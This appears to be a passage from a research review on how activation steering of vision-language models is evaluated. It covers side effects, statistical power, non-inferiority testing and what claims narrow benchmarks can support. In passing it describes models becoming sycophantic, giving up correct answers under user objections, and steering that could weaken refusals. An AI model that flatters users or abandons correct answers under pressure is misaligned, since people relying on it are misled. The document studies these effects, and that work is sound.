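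Their results, like those from Gan and colleagues' spatial questions, suggest that prompts may be a weaker alternative to steering in VLMs. A prompt asking for less sycophancy lowered LLaVA's sycophancy score from 69.1 to 67.4, while the steering vector lowered it to 39.4. A prompt asking for fewer refusals raised the refusal score from 64.3 to 69.8, while the vector lowered it to 33.4. However, these scores measure the model's preference between two given answers, and a better prompt might have done more.

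Wang and colleagues, who ran the joy experiment on Qwen2.5-Omni, came closest to publishing a matrix for a multimodal model. They steered towards each of five emotions (anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness) and had GPT-5.5 score the answers for all five. They call a vector specific if it raises the score for its target emotion by at least 0.15 more than the score for any other. The joy vector was specific in both Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-multimodal, the calm vector only in Phi-4, and the other three in neither.

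A vector can fail this test without having large side effects. In a separate test on Qwen, the same judge found that steering towards anger raised anger by only 0.024, an effect so small that it would fail whatever happened to the other emotions. The matrix's five columns are all emotions, so it can't show whether steering towards joy makes a model flatter users more or warn them less.

Wang and colleagues also ran random-direction controls with text, audio and image inputs, but they measured only the target emotion in these. In one example, steering towards joy turned a negative description of a picture from the anger category into a celebratory one. The classifier's joy score rose from 0.00 to 0.99, so the steering worked as intended, but a blind user who relied on the description would get the wrong idea of the scene.

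*Personality Vector* (2025) gives another reason to expect traits learned from text to affect how a model responds to pictures. It merged personality traits into a VLM's weights, rather than steering its activations, and asked the modified models how various scenes made them feel. They responded more favourably to pictures that matched their assigned personality.

Steering against hallucination might also affect sycophancy. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (2026) tested six unsteered medical VLMs and found that those that stayed closer to the image tended to give in more to pressure from the user. The rank correlation was 0.53 in magnitude, and its p-value is consistent with 18 data points, probably one for each model on each of three benchmarks. Results from the same model aren't independent, so this is weaker evidence than results from 18 separate models. Steering a model to stay closer to the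 image could improve its POPE and CHAIR scores while making it more sycophantic, but tests on unsteered models can't show whether this happens.

### Behaviours that need a picture

Some behaviours can change only when the input includes an image, such as how far a VLM relies on text inside the image. If a sticker on a box of mushrooms reads "edible", the model can report what the sticker says without claiming that the mushrooms are edible. Hufe and colleagues made CLIP more resistant to misleading text, but they intended that change. Nobody appears to have tested whether steering a VLM's tone or refusals changes how much it relies on such text.

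A related behaviour is following the image when it contradicts general knowledge. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) steers this behaviour with a vector computed from pairs of pictures, such as a blue banana and a yellow one. *Seeing or Knowing?* also steers it. Both studies change this behaviour on purpose, so they can't show whether steering towards something else, such as cheerfulness, would also change it.

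DSO measured how gender affects a model's choice between two people in pictures, but this was again the intended target of the steering. Choosing which of two strangers is the doctor is different from naming a stranger, which many developers want a VLM to refuse to do. Steering against over-refusal could weaken that refusal, but no published work seems to have measured this.

The effect of steering on descriptions of injuries also seems to be untested. A refusal vector could stop a VLM from describing a wound to a nurse, while a cheerful vector could make it describe a serious burn as minor. Counting refusals would detect only the first problem.

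*Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (2026) urges developers to test for increased bias before they deploy a steered VLM. The other behaviours could be tested with little new material. To measure reliance on text, for example, an engineer could take 100 photographs and make a copy of each with a false label in the scene. The steered and unsteered models would then answer the same question about both versions. If steering causes mistakes only on the labelled copies, it has made the model rely more on text. If it causes mistakes on the originals too, the model has probably lost some of its ability to recognise objects.

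## Which evaluations are too narrow to support deployment claims

People who use a publicly available steered VLM will send it blurred receipts, ask follow-up questions, write in several languages and upload pictures unlike any in its tests. Researchers who develop steering methods usually run a few benchmarks and report that the model kept its abilities. How well the results support that claim depends on how broad the claim is and how small a loss the benchmarks could detect.

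### What nine studies tested

The table compares nine studies of steered VLMs. The years are the models' release years. "No" refers to a paper's main results, a dash marks an unclear point, and quoted words are the researchers' own.

| Study | Models | Ability tests (items) | Reading text | Fluency | Unrelated behaviour | Strengths compared | Uncertainty | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
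| Steinberg and Gal | Qwen3-VL, Phi-4, InternVL3.5 (2025) | CountBench, EmbSpatial, RealWorldQA (—) | Target | No | No | No | Random heads only | "minimal collateral damage" |
| Fazli and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP (2023), LLaVA-NeXT (2024) | MMStar (1,500), CHAIR (500), AMBER (1,004) | No | No | No | No | No | Gains "do not reliably transfer" |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | POPE (—) | No | One of ten criteria | No | In one story | — | "preserving performance on off-target tasks" |
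| Zeng and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 (2023), Qwen2.5-VL (2025) | MM-Vet (218) | Part of MM-Vet | Part of MM-Vet | No | On LLaVA-1.5 | Attacks only | Abilities "virtually unchanged" |
| Zhu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 (2023), Qwen2-VL (2024) | MM-Vet, MMBench (—) | Part of MM-Vet | Part of MM-Vet | Over-refusal | On MiniGPT-4 | — | Similar MM-Vet trends on all three models |
| Hasanov and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6 (2024), Qwen3.5 (2026) | UNK-VQA (—), MM-UPD (2,095 pairs) | No | No | No | Yes | In one sweep | Needs audits before "any high-stakes use" |
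| Paes and colleagues | Llama-3.2 (2024), Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma-3 (2025) | MMMU, unambiguous pairs (—) | No | No | No | Yes | Standard errors | A theorem bounds the loss |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | GSM8K, perplexity (—) | No | Yes | Other emotions | Not for abilities | Target only | "without harming basic abilities" |
| Theodoridis and colleagues | Five small VLMs (—) | None (50 pictures) | No | No | No | Best of five counted | — | "we do not appear to break their behaviour" |

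The robot studies don't fit these columns because they score whole tasks instead of separate abilities.

Wang and colleagues, who steered Qwen2.5-Omni towards joy, make one of the broadest claims in the table, but they tested ability using only text. GSM8K was a weak test even of mathematics. Its problems take several steps to solve, and the paper's generation settings limit answers to 80 tokens. If that limit applied to GSM8K, it would have cut off many solutions before the final number, which may be why the unsteered model scored only 16 per cent. The scores, 16 per cent before steering and 18 per cent after, would also fit a test of just 50 problems, with eight and then nine answered correctly.

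The POPE test by Sivakumar and colleagues can't support their claim about off-target tasks, because it measured the behaviour they were steering.

Steinberg and Gal suggest that intervening at the right layers could counter malicious text in images "without degrading general visual reasoning", but only one setting in one model fits that description. They also warn that removing text might harm tasks they didn't test, such as reading charts or answering questions about structured documents. Their evidence supports this warning better than it supports the suggestion.

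The wording in *Dr. No* fits its evidence best. Hasanov and colleagues write that their scores rule out a model that refuses everything, but don't show whether unnecessary abstentions fall more heavily on some languages, groups of people or types of image. Before any high-stakes use, they want someone to check for this and a human to oversee the system.

### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "no drop"

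Suppose researchers run a model with and without steering on the same 200 questions. Steering breaks 12 answers that were right and repairs 8 that were wrong. With b broken answers, r repaired ones and n questions,

loss = (b − r) / n

standard error = √(b + r − (b − r)²/n) / n

The loss is 4/200, or 2 points, with a standard error of 2.2 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from about a 6.4-point loss to a 2.4-point gain.

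Researchers can test for significance using the 20 answers that changed. If steering were as likely to repair an answer as to break one, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 8 would occur about half the time (p = 0.50). The researchers could truthfully report no significant drop, but a test of this size would miss a real 2-point loss about six times out of seven.

With ten times as many questions and the same pattern, steering breaks 120 answers and repairs 80. The loss is still 2 points, but the margin of error is now 1.4 points, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 3.4. The drop is statistically significant even though steering breaks and repairs answers at the same rates as before.

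Papers that publish only the two total scores don't show how many answers steering broke and how many it repaired. Suppose the scores on the 200 questions were 75 and 73 per cent. A reader without those counts has to treat the two runs as separate samples, which almost doubles the margin of error to 8.6 points. Reporting them would take one extra line in a table.

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, show how to compare two conditions on the same questions. They asked unsteered text-only models trivia questions and then objected to the answers. Llama-3.2-1B switched from a right answer to a wrong one only after an emotional objection on 32 questions, and only after "Are you sure?" on 8. The other 124 questions had the same outcome under both objections, so they don't affect the test. A split this uneven would be very unlikely by chance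 (p = 0.001 after correcting for six comparisons). The same calculation can be used to compare steered and unsteered answers.

### Fixing the largest acceptable loss beforehand

An ordinary significance test checks for evidence of a loss, but an engineer who wants to deploy a model needs evidence that the loss is small. This can come from a non-inferiority test, which medical researchers use to check that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. The engineer first sets the largest acceptable loss, and the steered model passes only if the whole 95 per cent interval for the loss lies below that limit.

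With a limit of 4 points, the model fails the 200-question test because the loss could be as large as 6.4 points. It passes the 2,000-question test because the loss is at most 3.4 points, even though the drop is statistically significant. With a limit of 3 points, it fails both. The engineer has to choose the limit before seeing the results, since otherwise they could easily pick one that the model passes.

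A stricter limit on capability loss requires a test with more questions. The next table shows how many questions a test needs to give the steered model an 80 per cent chance of passing, assuming that steering causes no loss on average but switches 10 per cent of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If it switches 20 per cent, the test needs twice as many questions.

| Largest acceptable loss | Questions needed |
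|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 |
| 3 points | 870 |
| 2 points | 2,000 |
| 1 point | 7,800 |

MM-Vet has 218 questions. If steering changes 10 per cent of the answers, the margin of error for the change in score is about 4.2 points, rising to 5.9 if it changes 20 per cent. Zeng and colleagues report that SafeSteer lowered Qwen2.5-VL's total from 52.6 to 52.5. With the smaller margin, the true change could be anything from a 4.3-point loss to a 4.1-point gain. Even LLaVA-1.5's gain of 1.7 points would fail a test that allows a loss of at most 2 points, because its interval includes a loss of 2.5.

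These margins are estimates because the paper doesn't report how many answers changed. MM-Vet's grader can give partial credit, so many changes may be smaller than a full point, which would make the true margin narrower. But the grader may also score the same answer differently on two runs, which adds error.

The margins are much wider for individual abilities. The margin for MM-Vet's roughly 26 mathematics questions would be about 12 points, so the scores of 53.5 before SafeSteer and 53.1 after it are no evidence that Qwen2.5-VL kept its mathematical ability. The ASTRA evaluation used only 100 MM-Vet questions, which gives a margin of about 6 points for the total score.

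MMStar's 1,500 questions allow a firmer conclusion. In tests by Fazli and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT answered seven fewer questions correctly with AFTER, a net loss of about half a percentage point. If 10 per cent of the answers changed, the true loss was probably no more than about 2 points. This is fairly good evidence that AFTER lowers that model's average score on multiple-choice questions only slightly, if at all.

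Several researchers already set a limit on the loss, but they compare the limit with the measured loss instead of the top of its confidence interval. Hufe and colleagues set the limit at 1 point, Raj at 3 points, and Paes and colleagues at one standard error of the MMMU score. A limit of one standard error allows a larger loss when the test has fewer questions. On 100 questions, it would be about 5 points.

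The papers also tend to report uncertainty for the target effect but not for the capability loss. Wang and colleagues give a 95 per cent interval of 0.39 to 0.69 for the rise in joy, but none for GSM8K. Zeng and colleagues report how much attack success varied across eight types of attack, but give no uncertainty for MM-Vet.

### Questions a model can answer without the picture

Adding questions to an evaluation doesn't help if they don't test the ability at risk. Some questions in visual benchmarks don't require the image. For example, a model can answer "What colour is the ripe banana?" from general knowledge. According to Fazli and colleagues, MMStar consists of questions from existing benchmarks, with those that a model could solve from clues in the text or superficial visual shortcuts removed.

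Questions that a model can answer without the picture make a visual loss look smaller. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and the model can answer 40 from the text alone. It gets 30 of the other 60 right, for a total of 70. If steering then makes a fifth of those 30 answers wrong, the score drops 6 points to 64. If all 100 questions had needed the picture and the model had answered 50 correctly, the same damage would have lowered the score by 10 points. Even if steering left the model completely unable to use the picture, it would still score at least 40 on the original benchmark.

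Researchers can check whether steering has reduced a model's use of pictures by running the steered and unsteered versions again without them. Suppose the unsteered model scores 70 with pictures and 40 without, a difference of 30. If steering reduces the difference to 24, the model has lost a fifth of the benefit it got from the pictures. If the text-only score also falls, steering has damaged something besides vision.

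A model with enough general knowledge may be able to answer some of MMMU's college-level questions without the diagram, so the stable MMMU scores that Paes and colleagues report could hide some loss of visual ability.

Even a very precise test can miss such a loss completely. Phute and Balakrishnan used about 14,000 MMLU questions, which would give a margin of only about half a point if 10 per cent of the answers changed. That is more precise than any visual test in the table. But the questions contain no pictures, so a VLM that could no longer recognise common objects might get the same score.

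### Totals and selected settings

A stable total score can also hide changes that cancel out. With SafeSteer, MiniGPT-4 got better at recognition and spatial reasoning but worse at reading, and the gains helped hide the loss. That loss would matter to someone who wanted the model to read invoices.

Fazli and colleagues found that AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's mathematics score on MMStar but lowered its science score by more, for a net drop of just 0.7 points in the total.

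Choosing a method's settings on the test questions makes the loss look even smaller. Suppose a researcher tries 12 settings, each of which lowers the true score by 2 points, and the standard error of each result is 2.2 points, as in the example with 200 questions. If the errors are independent, the best of the 12 will on average appear to raise the score by 1.6 points. In practice, the settings are tested on the same questions, so their errors are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

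Zeng and colleagues may have gotten better results by choosing their settings on the same questions they used for testing. They compared layers, subspace sizes, steering strengths and numbers of steered tokens on LLaVA-1.5, using attack success and the MM-Vet score each time. Their main results use the same two measures, and they don't describe a separate set of questions for tuning. LLaVA-1.5 is the only one of their three models whose MM-Vet total rose.

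Hasanov and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose their own settings and the competing methods' thresholds. Yang and colleagues, who built SteerScope, instead chose each method's strength on SteerScope's English evaluation prompts, and they acknowledge that this could make the results look too good. They then kept the strength fixed when they tested other languages.

Testing a direction on the same data used to compute it can greatly inflate its score. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations that predicts whether the model will give in to an objection. In a pilot with 52 trials, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the trials they had used to compute it, but only 0.53 on held-out questions, where guessing would score 0.50. They had set 0.70 beforehand as the lowest useful score, and the direction also missed it in the full experiment, with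 0.58. Without the held-out questions, they might have steered with a direction that barely predicted whether the model would give in.

### Short answers and single turns

Most of the ability tests in the table score a letter, a "yes" or "no", or a short phrase. A user who asks for a description of a room or a summary of a contract needs a much longer answer, and damage may appear only in longer answers, as in the LLaVA-Bench results of Jana and colleagues. Wang and colleagues tested longer text than most, but their limit of 80 tokens allows only a few sentences, which is too little to show whether joyful steering makes the model repeat itself over a full page.

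The tests also end after one reply, but people often question a chat assistant's answers. Aamir and Bin Adil found that after an objection, Qwen2.5-1.5B changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8 per cent of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 43.1 per cent. When the first answer was wrong, the same objections led to the right one in only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent of trials, respectively. A benchmark that stopped after the first reply would have counted the abandoned answers as correct.

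Both models are small, text-only and unsteered, so the rates may be quite different for a VLM. But steering towards cheerfulness or agreement could plausibly make a model give in to objections more often without changing its score on any test in the table. Researchers could measure this by adding an objection after each benchmark answer and comparing the steered and unsteered models.

Automatic grading becomes less reliable when a model changes its answer during a conversation. If a model answers "Mars" and then writes that the answer is Venus, not Mars, a program that searches for "Mars" still marks it correct. Aamir and Bin Adil found that this kind of grading underestimated how often the models gave in by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. Steinberg and Gal grade model answers in a similar way.

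Using a language model as the judge avoids this mistake but can introduce others. In an early run by Aamir and Bin Adil, the program that read the judge's verdicts looked for "CORRECT" first and also found it inside "INCORRECT", so a small model got a perfect score on trivia questions. They noticed the bug because the score was impossible. A bug that shifted a steered model's score by 3 points would be much harder to notice.

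### Small models from 2023 and 2024

Four of the nine studies use LLaVA-1.5, which is three years old as of October 2026. Most of the models in the table have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Fazli and colleagues list this as a limitation and write that larger or newer models may respond differently.

Newer models could respond to steering better or worse than older ones. A stronger model has more ability to lose, but it might also keep its abilities in more separate parts of its activations, which would make steering safer. We can't tell from results on older models which effect is stronger.

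Even models of the same generation can differ widely. The text-removal setting that worked best for Qwen3-VL-4B sharply lowered the 8B model's score on RealWorldQA. In Aamir and Bin Adil's experiments, "Are you sure?" made Qwen give up right answers more often than an emotional objection did, and the reverse was true for Llama. Both differences were statistically significant. A side effect measured on one model may therefore differ in size, or even direction, in another.

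One practical reason to use these old models is that steering requires access to activations, which companies don't usually give outside researchers for their strongest models. Old models also make it easier to compare new results with earlier papers. This justifies using LLaVA-1.5 as a common reference, but a study that includes it could add one recent open model of a similar size with little extra work.

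### The case for narrow tests

Not every research paper should have to meet the standard of a product release. Steinberg and Gal mainly want to know where a VLM turns the text in an image into language, and they can answer that without testing fluency in five languages. A first paper on a method can be valuable even if it shows only that the method works on two benchmarks, because other researchers can then test it more widely.

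Full evaluations also take a lot of resources. Suppose a team tests three models at five steering strengths on ten abilities, with 2,000 questions per ability. Testing both the steering vector and a random vector of the same size would require 600,000 answers, before adding any long texts or human ratings. Yang and colleagues faced this problem even with text-only models. They ran the benchmarks that needed fewer resources for all 500 target concepts, but ran the more resource-intensive ones, including mathematics and jailbreaks, for only 50. They limited full fine-tuning to 20 concepts. If they had run everything, they might have had to leave out some of the 23 methods.

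Narrow tests can support narrow claims. Zeng and colleagues' results already support the claim that SafeSteer changed the MM-Vet totals of three models by −0.3 to +1.7 points, which is useful to know. The claim that SafeSteer leaves the model's capabilities virtually unchanged is too broad, because MM-Vet doesn't test every capability and its 218 questions can't detect every loss.

Aamir and Bin Adil take this care with a negative result. They conclude only that a single useful linear direction didn't appear in two small models, at the position they examined and with their number of trials, not that models have no internal representation of giving in to pressure. The same procedure also perfectly recovered a direction known to exist, one that marks whether the user had objected at all, so it can find a strong direction when one exists.

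Capability tests could use a similar check. Before reporting that steering did no harm, researchers could steer at a strength that visibly damages the model and confirm that their benchmark score falls. If it doesn't, a stable score at normal strength is very weak evidence that steering did no harm.

### What each claim would need

The next table lists the evidence that would support four claims, from the narrowest to the broadest. Each claim also requires the evidence listed for the claims above it.

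| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Steering changed this benchmark score by this much | Both versions of the model on the same questions, the numbers of broken and repaired answers, and settings chosen on other questions |
| Steering costs this model at most 2 points in reading | A limit fixed beforehand and about 2,000 reading questions that need the picture, at the strength the claim refers to |
| Steering preserves the model's general abilities | Similar tests of counting, spatial reasoning and problem-solving, long answers checked for fluency and informativeness, tests of unrelated behaviour, a trade-off curve and several recent models |
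| This steered product is ready for release | The product's own model and settings, a sample of real requests and longer conversations in the languages its users speak, separate results for groups at risk, human checks and monitoring after release |

Hasanov and colleagues come close to having the evidence for the narrowest claim, but they would need to publish how many answers steering broke and how many it repaired. None of the nine studies has the evidence for a claim about general abilities, although the researchers who wrote "virtually unchanged" and "without harming basic abilities" made one.

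A product needs different limits on capability loss for different abilities. The developer of a museum guide might accept a 5-point loss in mathematics but almost none in reading labels. In an app that describes surroundings to blind users, failing to mention an approaching car is much more serious than an awkward sentence, so the developer would need a separate limit for missed hazards. An average score can't replace these limits because it weights every question equally.

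If a company checks n conversations and finds no serious failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 conversations without a serious failure, the rate could still be about 1 per cent, which would mean 10,000 failures a month for a service that handles a million conversations a month. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 conversations without a serious failure. Few companies will check that many before release, so most will have to keep sampling conversations afterwards and be ready to turn the steering off.
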